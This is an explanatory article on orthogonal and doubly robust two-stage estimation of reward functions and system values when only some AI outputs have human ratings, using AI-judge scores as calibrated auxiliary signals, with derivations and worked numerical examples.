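# Estimating reward functions from partly observed human evaluations: orthogonal two-stage methods and how first-stage error propagates

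## The problem: people have judged only part of the data

Orthogonal two-stage methods are statistical methods for estimating an average, or a whole function, when the analyst must first estimate another function. They come from medical statistics and econometrics, where outcomes can be missing and treatments are not assigned at random. Researchers have recently started using them to evaluate AI systems, because human judgements are expensive and automated scores cost almost nothing.

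Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses that a language model wrote to users' requests. A second language model, acting as a judge, has scored all 10,000 on a scale from 1 to 10. People have rated 1,000 of them on the same scale. The developer also knows each request's type, each response's length and which version of the model wrote it. The developer wants to know what average rating people would give all 10,000 responses, and for which types of request the average would be lower.

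Y is the human rating of a response, and A, the AI signal, is the judge's score. The label indicator L is 1 if a person rated the response and 0 if not. X is everything recorded about a response, including A. A reward function gives the expected human evaluation of a response in a given context, such as a type of request. The term also covers other measures of worth and things other than responses. A system's value is its average reward over all the cases it handles.

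AI judges and people disagree by amounts that vary, so averaging the judge's 10,000 scores, the simplest approach, is not a reliable substitute for human ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an AI judge's scores with those of three volunteers, who rated a random subsample of the same outputs. The rank correlation between the judge and the volunteers' consensus (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation) was 0.575 for image generation but only 0.171 and 0.156 for two writing tasks. The judge also gave higher scores than people did, and the difference depended on the model family. Outputs from GPT-family models averaged 3.85 from the judge and 3.52 from people, while outputs from Claude-family models averaged 3.56 and 3.40. The gap between the two families was therefore 0.29 on the judge's scores, more than twice the 0.12 on people's scores.

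Judges also give many responses similar scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, one judge (Llama 70B) scored the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs and another (InternLM2.5 20B) in only 16.9%, largely because of ties.

AI scores that are poor substitutes for human scores can still be good predictors of them. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, asked GPT-5-mini to predict the score reviewers would give a conference paper, and its answers were off by about 1.87 points on average. They then fitted a regression from the same model's scores on separate aspects of the paper to the reviewers' real scores, and the error fell to about 0.70. The AI's scores therefore carried information about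 human judgement, but some human judgements were needed to calibrate them before that information was usable.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this as moving the judge from a substitutive to an auxiliary role. Kim's design is the same as the developer's, with AI ratings for everything and human ratings for a subsample. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, make a similar distinction for simulated participants in behavioural research. Researchers often check that simulated and human answers agree on some cases and then treat them as interchangeable on the rest, which is risky. In a comparison of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant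 in people. Statistical calibration instead keeps a human sample in the analysis and uses it to correct the simulated answers, under assumptions that the researcher has to state.

The obvious way to calibrate is to train a model on the 1,000 rated responses, predict a rating for all 10,000 and average the predictions. The trained model, $\hat m$, estimates the outcome model, $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$. Here $m$ is a nuisance function, meaning that the developer needs it only to estimate the target. Putting $\hat m$ into the formula for the target without correction gives a plug-in estimate. If $\hat m$ is 0.3 points too high on average, the plug-in estimate of the value is also 0.3 points too high.

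### Missing items and missing factors

In the developer's data whole items lack a human judgement. A response either has a rating or has none.

Judgements can also be missing within an item. Tan and colleagues split the review of a paper into ten factors, such as rigour, originality and clarity. An AI system scores all ten, but a person judges only a few because each judgement takes expert time. Write H for the human judgements on the factors and $H_S$ for those on a chosen subset S. The past papers used for training have human judgements on every factor and an overall score Y, so judgements are missing only for new papers, where somebody has to decide which factors to ask about.

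The reward function then measures the worth of asking. If $m_S(A, H_S)$ is the expected overall score given the AI signal and the chosen human judgements, the reward for subset S in context v is

$$R_S(v) = E[\,m_S(A,H_S)^2 \mid V = v\,],$$

where V is whatever information the choice of subset may depend on. The square comes from a standard identity: the average squared error of the best prediction equals the variance of Y minus the variance of that prediction. A subset whose predictions vary more from paper to paper leaves less error behind, and since every subset's predictions have the same mean, a larger variance means a larger average square.

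The two situations need different nuisance functions. When items are missing, the developer must know or estimate how likely each response was to be rated. When factors are missing only for new papers, the past papers are complete, so $m_S$ is the only nuisance function.

### What makes the target recoverable

Nobody can learn what people think of unrated responses without assuming something about how those responses came to be unrated. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, state the usual assumption in one line, which in the present notation reads

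$$P(L=1 \mid Y, X) = P(L=1 \mid X) = e(X) > 0.$$

The equality means that among responses that match on everything recorded, the chance of being rated does not depend on what the rating would be. Statisticians call such data missing at random. The name is slightly misleading, because the chance of being rated may depend heavily on X. *Missing data approaches for probability regression models with missing outcomes with applications* contrasts this with the stricter condition of data missing completely at random, where that chance depends on nothing about the response. The inequality means that every kind of response had some chance of being rated.

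An invented example shows both. Suppose the judge scored half the responses high and half low, and people would give the high half 8 on average and the low half 4. The true mean is 6. The developer thinks low-scoring responses deserve more attention, so sends raters 900 of them and 100 high-scoring ones. The mean of the 1,000 ratings is 4.4.

There are two ways back to 6. One is to average within each half and then weight the halves by their true size: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4. The other is to divide each rating by the probability that the response had of getting one, which was 100 in 5,000 (0.02) for the high half and 900 in 5,000 (0.18) for the low half. That gives (100 × 8/0.02 + 900 × 4/0.18)/10,000, again 6. Bang and Robins write the general versions as

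$$E[Y] = E\{E[Y \mid L=1, X]\} = E\{LY/e(X)\}.$$

Had the developer sent no high-scoring responses at all, the 8 would appear nowhere in the data and neither formula could produce it.

A bias that looks small can still make a confidence interval miss the true value. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) built an artificial population with a mean of 210 in which half the people respond. Respondents average 200 and the rest 220, so the respondents' mean is too low by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 500 respondents, the standard error of that mean is below 2, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval would almost never contain 210.

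Kang and Schafer call this assumption unrealistic in many applications, though they still use it as a benchmark. Its plausibility depends largely on who chose the sample. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, distinguish data missing by design from data missing by happenstance. If a developer draws the rated sample by a rule based on recorded features, the missingness is by design, so the equality holds by construction and $e$ is known exactly. Kim relies on this case. When users volunteer ratings, annoyed users may rate more often for reasons that no recorded feature captures, and then the guarantees no longer hold.

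### When one regression is enough

The assumption has a convenient consequence. Among responses with the same X, the rated ones are typical, so $E[Y \mid X, L=1] = E[Y \mid X]$. If the developer wants the expected rating as a function of all of X, an ordinary regression of ratings on X among the 1,000 rated responses will do. No second stage is needed. More generally, one regression suffices whenever the target's features include everything that drove the labelling. (It should still fit well where ratings are thin. Kang and Schafer warn that a wrong regression model does most harm when rated and unrated cases look very different, because its predictions for the unrated ones are then extrapolations.)

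Often, though, the target uses fewer features than the labelling did. The developer may want a reward function that depends only on the type of request, V, even though the labelling depended on the judge's score. Regressing the ratings on V alone repeats the mistake behind the 4.4 within every type of request. But adding the judge's score to the regression produces a different function, which nobody can run without the judge. Coston and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, studied this problem for decision support, where some factors that shaped past decisions are unavailable or not permitted when the prediction model runs. A follow-up, *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), splits the features as X = (V, U), with all of X recorded in the training data but only V in the population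 where the predictions will be used. The two-stage remedy is to model the outcome with all of X, then regress a corrected version of that model's predictions on V.

A value is the extreme case because the target doesn't depend on any features. Two stages can help even when the 1,000 rated responses are a simple random sample. The mean of their ratings is then unbiased, but it doesn't use the AI signal on the other 9,000 responses, which can make the estimate more precise.

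Nonlinear targets such as $R_S$ need a correction for another reason. Suppose that for some paper the true expected score is 8 and the fitted model gives 8.3, a first-stage error of 0.3. The plug-in square is then 68.89 instead of 64. The excess of 4.89 is the sum of $2 \times 8 \times 0.3 = 4.8$ and $0.3^2 = 0.09$. An orthogonal correction removes the 4.8 on average and leaves an error of size 0.09.

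### What a convergence rate means

The usual measure of how wrong $\hat m$ is, root-mean-square error, is the square root of its average squared error across responses. A convergence rate describes how fast this error shrinks as the number of human ratings, n, grows. The error of a simple mean shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of ratings halves the error.

Flexible models learn more slowly as ratings are added. Tan and colleagues cite the classical result that, with $n$ ratings, the error in estimating a function of $d$ features with $s$ derivatives can shrink no faster than $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. With two derivatives and four features, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many ratings. With twelve features, it takes 256 times as many.

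With the developer's 1,000 ratings, and the unknown constants set to one for illustration, sampling noise of order $n^{-1/2}$ is about 0.032, and a model with rate $n^{-1/4}$ has an error of about 0.178. A plug-in average can be off by that whole error, which is 5.6 times the noise. With 10,000 ratings, the noise falls to 0.01 and the error to 0.1. The estimate has improved, but its bias is now ten times the noise, so a confidence interval that allows only for noise is less likely to contain the truth than before.

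The errors of $\hat m$ generally don't cancel out, even over thousands of responses, as *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) explains. Machine-learning methods pull predictions towards simpler patterns to reduce variance, and this introduces a bias that does not average to zero.

If the first-stage error affects the final estimate only through its square, an error of 0.178 becomes 0.032, which is level with the noise. When the first-stage error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square fades relative to the noise as ratings accumulate, and the final estimate reaches the oracle rate, the rate it would have if the true $m$ were known. This explains the result in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019) that a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ suffices for the nuisance functions when a fixed number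 of parameters describes the target.

### The procedure in outline

For the developer's data the method goes as follows.

1. Split the 10,000 responses at random into five folds of 2,000, each with about 200 human ratings.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit the outcome model on the 800 or so rated responses in the other four. If the labelling probability is unknown, fit a model for that too, on all 8,000.
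3. Predict the human rating of every response in the fold set aside. Repeat until each fold has had its turn.
4. Compute a pseudo-outcome for each response, which is the predicted rating plus, where a person rated the response, a correction based on the gap between rating and prediction.
5. Regress the 10,000 pseudo-outcomes on the features of interest, or simply average them if the target is a value.

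Foster and Syrgkanis analyse a simpler version that splits the data once, fitting the nuisance functions on one half and the target on the other. This wastes data when the target is a single number, so Chernozhukov and colleagues swap the halves, repeat the estimate and average the two results, which they call cross-fitting. The five folds above use the same idea with larger training sets.

### Where the method came from

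Survey statisticians developed parts of this approach early. Horvitz and Thompson proposed weighting by inverse probabilities in 1952, and in the 1970s Cassel, Särndal and Wretman combined such weights with regression predictions. In 1959, Jerzy Neyman constructed estimating equations on which small errors in nuisance parameters have no first-order effect, a property now called Neyman orthogonality. Over the following decades, researchers in semiparametric statistics, which studies models with a few parameters of interest and an otherwise unrestricted function, took up this idea. Their central question was when one can estimate the parameters at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate even though the estimate of the function converges more slowly.

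The epidemiologist James Robins and his co-authors largely developed the link between causal inference and missing data. Donald Rubin pointed out in 1978 that causal inference is a missing-data problem, since nobody observes what would have happened under the other treatment. Robins saw in 1986 that missing-data problems are also causal inference problems. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), this view let Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky apply semiparametric efficiency theory to incomplete data from 1992 on. In 1999 Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins noticed that the estimator Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao had published in 1994 was doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the truth if either the outcome model or the model of the labelling probability is right. Its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the bias is second-order even when both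 models are somewhat wrong.

Researchers soon disagreed about how much double robustness helps in practice. Bang and Robins argued for routine use because it gives the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer replied with a simulation in which both models were wrong but looked fine on the usual checks, and none of the doubly robust methods they tried beat plain regression prediction. The two positions are compatible because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is small if both models are nearly right but may not be if both are wrong.

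Early theory also required nuisance functions of limited complexity, which ruled out most machine learning methods. Chernozhukov and colleagues removed that restriction by combining Neyman's orthogonality with cross-fitting, so analysts can use random forests, neural networks or any other method that predicts well enough. In one of their simulations, which used a random forest to estimate the nuisance functions, the conventional estimates fell well to one side of the true value, while the orthogonal estimates from the same data centred on it. Their target was a single number or a short list of numbers. Foster and Syrgkanis extended the theory to targets that are functions, as a reward function is, and their applications include missing data. Kim, and Tan and colleagues, have since applied the approach to human evaluation. Kim uses the variance of a doubly robust estimator to calculate how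 many human and AI ratings a study needs, while Tan and colleagues estimate which factors of an item are worth having a person evaluate.

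## Building an outcome that cancels first-order error

The pseudo-outcomes from step 4 have to average to the right value even though the models behind them are somewhat wrong. A well-chosen formula can make the average insensitive to small errors in those models, though no formula can protect it from arbitrary errors. Neyman orthogonality defines this insensitivity precisely.

### Neyman orthogonality as a derivative

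Let $\eta_0$ stand for the true nuisance functions, such as the outcome model and the labelling probability, and let $\theta_0$ be the number that the analyst wants. The analyst finds $\theta_0$ by solving an equation of the form

$$E[\psi(W;\theta_0,\eta_0)] = 0,$$

where W is the data on one item and $\psi$ is a known formula that statisticians call a score (no relation to the scores that judges give). For the average rating, the simplest score is $m(X) - \theta$. Setting its mean to zero gives $\theta = E[m(X)]$, which is the plug-in approach.

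Now take any wrong set of nuisance functions $\eta$ and slide from the truth towards it, along $\eta_r = \eta_0 + r(\eta - \eta_0)$. At $r=0$ the functions are right and at $r=1$ they are as wrong as $\eta$. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the score Neyman orthogonal if

$$\frac{d}{dr}\,E[\psi(W;\theta_0,\eta_r)]\Big|_{r=0} = 0$$

for every $\eta$ that the fitted models might plausibly turn out to be. This is a directional derivative, also called a Gateaux derivative. A function can be wrong in endlessly many ways (too high for long responses, say, or too low for questions about code). Each way is a direction, and the derivative has to vanish in all of them. In words, as Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, put it, a small move away from the true nuisance functions in any direction leaves the equation as it was.

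The score $m(X)-\theta$ fails this test. Let $\delta = \hat m - m$ be the first-stage error. The mean of the score along the path is $rE[\delta]$, so its derivative in $r$ is $E[\delta]$, which is zero only if the errors cancel on average.

Orthogonality removes the part of the error proportional to r but may leave a part proportional to $r^2$, which falls to a hundredth when the models' errors fall to a tenth. Chernozhukov and colleagues also allow a derivative that is not exactly zero, provided that it shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and so becomes negligible relative to the sampling noise. Ahrens and colleagues list other names for the same idea, including "locally robust moments" and "debiased moments".

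A reward function is a whole curve, so one equation isn't enough. The analyst estimates it by choosing the function f that minimises the squared loss $E[(\phi(\eta) - f(V))^2]$, where $\phi$ is the pseudo-outcome and V the features of interest. Foster and Syrgkanis therefore put the condition on the loss. Its slope with respect to f must not change, to first order, when $\eta$ moves away from the truth. For a squared loss, it is enough that

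$$\frac{d}{dr}\,E[\phi(\eta_r) \mid V]\Big|_{r=0} = 0.$$

An analyst can therefore check any proposed pseudo-outcome by putting in the fitted models, working out the conditional mean, subtracting the target, and seeing whether any term is proportional to a single error. The derivations below do this for three targets. They treat the fitted models as fixed functions, which is legitimate if the analyst fitted them on other items.

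### The average rating when most ratings are missing

Suppose that raters simply mark each response acceptable (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), so that $m(X)$ is the probability that a person finds the response acceptable. The pseudo-outcome is

$$\phi = m(X) + \frac{L}{e(X)}\,(Y - m(X)).$$

The correction applies only to rated responses, where L is 1. It multiplies the gap between rating and prediction by $1/e$, because each rated response represents $1/e$ responses like it. Statisticians call the prediction plus this correction the augmented inverse-probability-weighted outcome, and it is the basis of the 1994 estimator by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. Foster and Syrgkanis use the same formula for treatment effects, with "received this treatment" in place of "received a rating".

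With the fitted functions $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ in place of the true ones, the conditional mean is

$$\begin{aligned}
E[\hat\phi \mid X] &= \hat m + \frac{1}{\hat e}\,E[L(Y-\hat m)\mid X]\\
&= \hat m + \frac{e}{\hat e}\,(m - \hat m)\\
&= m + \delta - \frac{e}{\hat e}\,\delta\\
&= m + \delta\left(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the missing-at-random assumption, under which the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The bias is $\delta(1 - e/\hat e) = \delta(\hat e - e)/\hat e$. It contains the error in the outcome model multiplied by the error in the labelling probability, and no term with only one of them.

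Take 100 responses with identical recorded features. People would accept 60 of them, so $m = 0.6$, but the fitted model gives $\hat m = 0.8$. Raters saw 10 of the 100, so $e = 0.10$, while the analyst's estimate is $\hat e = 0.125$. Three estimates of the acceptance rate are then available:

- The plug-in estimate is 0.80, an error of +0.20.
- Weighting alone, which averages $LY/\hat e$ and uses no outcome model, gives $(0.10/0.125) \times 0.6 = 0.48$, an error of −0.12.
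- The corrected outcome averages $0.6 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.64$, an error of +0.04.

The 0.64 is an average over 100 responses. The 90 unrated responses each get 0.8. If the 10 rated responses are typical, people accepted six of them and rejected four. Each accepted response gets $0.8 + 0.2/0.125 = 2.4$, and each rejected one gets $0.8 - 0.8/0.125 = -5.6$. The total is 72 + 14.4 − 22.4 = 64.

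Individual pseudo-outcomes can take values that are impossible for a probability, such as 2.4 or −5.6. These values don't cause bias, because the second stage uses only their averages, but they do add noise, and in a small sample even the average can fall outside the possible range. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*, describes an alternative called targeted maximum likelihood estimation. It adjusts the fitted model until the average correction is about zero and then uses the adjusted model as a plug-in, which keeps the estimate within bounds.

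Shrinking the errors makes the derivative condition easier to believe. In the table, the true values stay the same, and both $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ are closer to them.

| Size of both first-stage errors | Plug-in error | Error of weighting alone | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +0.200 | −0.120 | +0.0400 |
| Half | +0.100 | −0.067 | +0.0111 |
| A tenth | +0.020 | −0.015 | +0.0005 |

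When the first-stage errors shrink to a tenth of their original size, the plug-in error also shrinks to a tenth and the error from weighting alone to about an eighth, but the corrected error shrinks to about an eightieth.

Weighting alone is unbiased if $\hat e$ is right, but it isn't orthogonal, because its bias, $-m(1 - e/\hat e)$, is first-order in the error of $\hat e$. For this reason, Ahrens and colleagues advise against combining the weighting-only score with generic machine-learning methods, except in designs where the analyst knows the probability. The correction multiplies the same factor, $(1 - e/\hat e)$, by the model's error $\delta$ instead of by the whole acceptance rate $m$.

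The exception matters a great deal for human evaluation, because if a developer draws the rated sample by a known rule, then $\hat e = e$ and the bias is exactly zero for any outcome model. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the simplest such design, in which people label a random subset and an AI judge labels everything. They show that prediction-powered inference is unbiased at every sample size. This estimator averages the AI judge's labels over the responses without human labels, then subtracts the average amount by which the judge's labels exceed the human labels where both exist. A bad judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The efficient version that Chen and colleagues derive replaces the judge's raw label with the expected human label given the judge's label.

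### The expected squared prediction

Selective human review needs a different target, the reward $R_S(v)$ of Tan and colleagues. This reward is the average squared prediction from the AI signal and a subset $S$ of human judgements, where $V$ is a summary of the AI signal. We can drop the subscript on $m_S$ while we discuss only one subset.

The plug-in, $\hat m^2$, misses by $2m\delta + \delta^2$, and the part proportional to $\delta$ has to go. Tan and colleagues use the pseudo-outcome

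$$\phi = 2Ym - m^2.$$

Since the mean of Y given the AI signal and the chosen human judgements is $m$, the mean of $\phi$ is $2m^2 - m^2 = m^2$, as it should be. With the fitted model,

$$\begin{aligned}
E[2Y\hat m - \hat m^2 \mid A, H_S] &= 2m\hat m - \hat m^2\\
&= m^2 - (\hat m - m)^2\\
&= m^2 - \delta^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The corrected version has bias $-\delta^2$ for papers with given features, and $-E[\delta^2 \mid V=v]$ for the reward in context v. With the earlier values ($m = 0.6$, $\hat m = 0.8$), the true value is 0.36. The plug-in gives 0.64, an error of +0.28, while the corrected version gives $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.64 = 0.32$, an error of −0.04.

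Tan and colleagues also expand the pseudo-outcome for a single paper. Writing $\varepsilon = Y - m$ for the part of the overall score that the features can't predict,

$$\hat\phi = \phi + 2\delta\varepsilon - \delta^2.$$

Each paper still has a first-order term, but it is multiplied by $\varepsilon$, which averages zero given the features. It therefore adds noise but no bias, as long as $\hat m$ was estimated from other papers, so that $\delta$ is unrelated to this paper's $\varepsilon$. Their convergence theorem starts from this expansion.

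The minus sign in this formula also has a geometric explanation. The formula equals $\hat m^2 + 2\hat m(Y - \hat m)$, which is the plug-in plus the slope of the square, $2\hat m$, times the gap between outcome and prediction. Its average is the value, at the true $m$, of the line tangent to the curve $m^2$ at $\hat m$. Because the parabola opens upwards, this line lies below it everywhere except where they touch. The corrected reward can therefore be too low on average, but never too high.

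The other comes from rearranging the squares:

$$2Y\hat m - \hat m^2 = Y^2 - (Y-\hat m)^2.$$

The last term is the model's squared prediction error on a paper it wasn't trained on. $Y^2$ doesn't depend on which subset of judgements the model used, so if every candidate subset is evaluated on the same papers, ranking the subsets by average corrected reward is the same as ranking their models by held-out squared error. The bias is then how much worse the fitted model predicts than the best possible one.

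The correction understates the reward most for the subset whose model is hardest to fit, which can make the wrong subset look better. Suppose two subsets have true rewards of 0.36 and 0.34, and their models have average squared errors of 0.04 and 0.01. The corrected rewards are 0.32 and 0.33, so the second subset wrongly ranks higher. Although the errors are second-order, they differ by 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 difference in true reward.

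### When the human factors are missing too

In practice, people may have reviewed only some of the past papers, leaving the analyst with only the AI signal for the others. The analyst then can't compute $2Y\hat m - \hat m^2$ for an unreviewed paper, because $Y$ is missing and so is $H_S$, which the prediction $\hat m(A,H_S)$ requires.

A further nuisance function fills the gap:

$$q(A) = E[m(A,H_S)^2 \mid A],$$

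the average squared prediction among papers with the same AI signal. The labelling probability must now be a function of A, and the missing-at-random assumption covers the factors as well as the overall score.

The target now depends on two nested models, since q is an average of squares of m. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026), which treats regressions whose outcome is itself a model's prediction, builds the corrections one after the other. It corrects for the later model first, then differentiates the corrected expression with respect to the earlier model while holding the later one fixed. Applied here, the steps are these:

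1. Start from $q(A)$, which is available for every paper.
2. Correct for errors in q, using the reviewed papers: add $(L/e)(m^2 - q)$.
3. That expression contains $m^2$, so correct for errors in m. The slope of $m^2$ is $2m$, so add $(L/e)\,2m(Y-m)$.

The sum simplifies to

$$\phi = q + \frac{L}{e}\,(2Ym - m^2 - q).$$

This is the missing-ratings formula with $2Ym - m^2$ in the place of the rating and q in the place of the outcome model. For its bias, write $d = \hat q - q$ for the error in the new nuisance function. The previous derivation already gives the mean of $2Y\hat m - \hat m^2$ given A as $q - E[\delta^2\mid A]$, so

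$$\begin{aligned}
E[\hat\phi\mid A] &= \hat q + \frac{e}{\hat e}\left(q - E[\delta^2\mid A] - \hat q\right)\\
&= q + d\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right) - \frac{e}{\hat e}\,E[\delta^2\mid A].
\end{aligned}$$

The bias includes both earlier kinds, a product of errors (now in q and e) and a squared error in m. Every term is second-order, so the pseudo-outcome is orthogonal. Because V is a summary of A, averaging over A within a context gives the bias of the reward in that context.

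With the same numbers, suppose for simplicity that $m = 0.6$ and $\hat m = 0.8$ for every paper with a given AI signal. Then $q = 0.36$. If the analyst estimates $q$ by averaging $\hat m^2$, the estimate is 0.64 and $d = 0.28$. With $e/\hat e = 0.8$, the bias is $0.28 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.024$, and the corrected value is 0.384. This is closer to 0.36 than the 0.32 from complete data, but only because a positive error and a negative one happen to partly offset each other.

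A more careful analyst would estimate q by regressing $2Y\hat m - \hat m^2$ on A among the reviewed papers, instead of averaging $\hat m^2$. Ignoring the regression's own error, $\hat q$ is then 0.32 and d is −0.04, because the regression's outcome has no first-order error. The bias becomes $-0.04 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.04 = -0.04$. This is slightly worse than averaging in this example, because the two bias terms no longer offset each other. The regression is still the better choice in general, since d is now second-order in $\delta$ and its product with the error in $\hat e$ is smaller still.

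### What a known labelling probability can and cannot remove

When $\hat e = e$, the bias in the average rating, $\delta(1-e/\hat e)$, is zero. For the squared prediction with missing factors, the product term in the bias vanishes but $-E[\delta^2\mid A]$ remains. The complete-data formula doesn't contain the labelling probability, so its $-\delta^2$ term also remains. In the running example, knowing $e$ would give exactly 0.60 for the acceptance rate, but 0.32 instead of the correct 0.36 for the squared prediction.

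The difference comes from whether the target is linear or quadratic in $m$. To correct an average rating, the analyst only needs to subtract the model's average error, which a properly weighted random sample of ratings estimates without bias. To correct a square, the analyst needs to subtract $\hat m^2 - m^2$, which depends on the unknown error at each point and not only on its average. The ratings can correct the part that is linear in the error, but the quadratic part remains however carefully the analyst chooses whom to sample, and only a better $\hat m$ can reduce it.

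The same thing happens with other curved targets. In *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios*, Ge and Díaz (2026) build pseudo-outcomes for treatment effects expressed as ratios, such as the risk ratio, which divides the probability of an outcome under treatment by its probability without treatment. The remaining error consists of products of treatment-probability errors with outcome-model errors, plus a term quadratic in the outcome-model errors. Both parts vanish if the outcome models are exactly right, but the quadratic term generally remains even when the treatment probabilities are exactly right. For an average, getting either one exactly right is enough to remove this error.

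### Double robustness is a stronger property

The augmented outcome is doubly robust because the bias formula for the average rating contains one factor that is zero when $\hat m = m$ and another that is zero when $\hat e = e$. The bias is therefore zero if either model is correct. In the example, correcting either model changes the estimate from 0.64 to 0.60.

Orthogonality concerns small errors near the truth, whereas double robustness also covers large errors, but only in one model at a time. Foster and Syrgkanis describe orthogonality as the weaker condition. If the conditional mean stays correct for every $\hat m$ when e is right, then its derivative in any $\hat m$ direction is zero at the truth. The same holds for $\hat e$ when m is right. For a smooth formula, the derivative is then also zero in every combined direction, so double robustness implies orthogonality.

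An orthogonal outcome need not be doubly robust. For example, $2Ym - m^2$ is orthogonal, but m is its only nuisance function, so no second model can compensate when $\hat m$ is badly wrong. Kennedy gives a similar standard example, estimating the average height of a probability density p, which is the integral of $p^2$. The corrected estimator's bias is minus the integral of $(\hat p - p)^2$. Kennedy says this estimator is not doubly robust, though its error is still second-order.

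When factors are missing, the pseudo-outcome is doubly robust with respect to q and e, but only if m is right. *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "partially double-robust" for a construction whose robustness is also partial. It estimates upper and lower bounds on treatment effects when some confounders may be hidden. One of its nuisance functions is a quantile of the outcome, and errors in it enter only at second order. These errors can only widen the bounds, so their effect, like $-\delta^2$, goes in only one direction.

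*Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) proves the two properties separately within one theorem. The theorem first shows that the conditional mean is right if, for each treatment plan being compared, either all the outcome regressions are correct or both the treatment model and the study dropout model are. It then shows that the derivative at the truth is zero along every smooth path. The first result helps when the outcome model is badly wrong but the other two models are correct. The second is useful when all the models are slightly wrong, as is normal with machine learning.

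When the error is a product of two models' errors, one model may also converge slowly, even slower than $n^{-1/4}$, as long as the other converges fast, as *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) notes. The term $-\delta^2$ doesn't allow this, because both of its factors are the same error.

Neither property guarantees that the correction helps when both models are bad. The corrected bias for the average rating is the plug-in error times $(1-e/\hat e)$. If $\hat e$ is less than half of $e$, that factor is below −1 and the correction increases the size of the bias. In the running example, an estimate of $\hat e = 0.025$ gives a bias of $0.2 \times (1-4) = -0.6$, three times the size of the plug-in error. This is one way to get the kind of result Kang and Schafer reported, in which doubly robust methods failed to beat plain regression.

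### Finding the correction for a new target

So far the formulas have arrived ready-made, or nearly so. Neyman's own construction, which Chernozhukov and colleagues review, covers models with a finite list of parameters. Suppose the analyst estimates a target $\theta$ and nuisance parameters $\beta$ by maximising a likelihood $\ell$. The derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $\theta$ is a score, but usually not an orthogonal one. Neyman subtracted a multiple of the derivative with respect to $\beta$,

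$$\psi = \partial_\theta \ell - \mu\,\partial_\beta \ell,$$

and chose $\mu$ so that the effects of a small change in $\beta$ cancel. The price is that $\mu$ is a new unknown. Chernozhukov and colleagues remark that orthogonal scores in other settings also tend to bring in extra nuisance parameters, and the labelling probability plays that part for the average rating. The squared prediction with complete data escapes because the multiplier it needs, $2m$, is a function that the analyst is estimating anyway.

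When the nuisance is a whole function, the general tool is the influence function. Imagine mixing a tiny extra share of one particular data point into the population. The influence function gives the rate at which the target moves in response. For a plain average the answer is $Y - \theta$, since a point above the average pulls it up. Kennedy gives rules that make the calculation short for harder targets: pretend that the data are discrete, apply the ordinary product and chain rules of calculus, and use one building block. The building block is the influence function of a conditional mean $E[Y\mid X=x]$, which is

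$$\frac{\mathbb{1}(X=x)}{P(X=x)}\,(Y - E[Y\mid X=x]),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(X=x)$ is 1 if the data point has features x and 0 if not.

For the average rating, write the target as $\theta = \sum_x m(x)p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the share of responses with features x. Ratings exist only where L = 1, so the building block for $m(x)$ uses rated responses only, and $P(X=x, L=1) = e(x)p(x)$. The product rule gives

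$$\sum_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(X=x)\,L}{e(x)p(x)}\,(Y-m(x))\,p(x) + m(x)\{\mathbb{1}(X=x)-p(x)\}\right] = \frac{L}{e}(Y-m) + m - \theta.$$

Dropping the constant $-\theta$ leaves the augmented outcome. For the squared prediction with complete data, $x$ stands for a combination of AI signal and human judgements, the target is $\sum_x m(x)^2p(x)$, and the chain rule puts $2m(x)$ in front of the residual. The result is $2m(Y-m) + m^2 - \theta$, which simplifies to the earlier $2Ym - m^2$ minus the constant $\theta$. Kennedy estimates that the rules produce the average-outcome formula in four lines, compared with about two pages for the fully general method. Because the derivation treats the data as discrete only for convenience, the analyst should still check the answer, as the bias calculations above do.

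A Taylor expansion shows why adding an influence function cancels first-order error. Kennedy expands the target around the fitted models, as one would expand an ordinary function around a point. The plug-in error then equals a remainder, made up of squares and products of errors, minus the average of the influence function evaluated at the fitted models. Estimating that average from the data and adding it to the plug-in cancels the first-order term and leaves the remainder. Statisticians call this a one-step correction. *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (2016) applies the same idea to estimating equations in general and shows that, for some smoothing methods, the analyst can compute the adjustment by differentiating the average of the original equation, without deriving a formula by hand.

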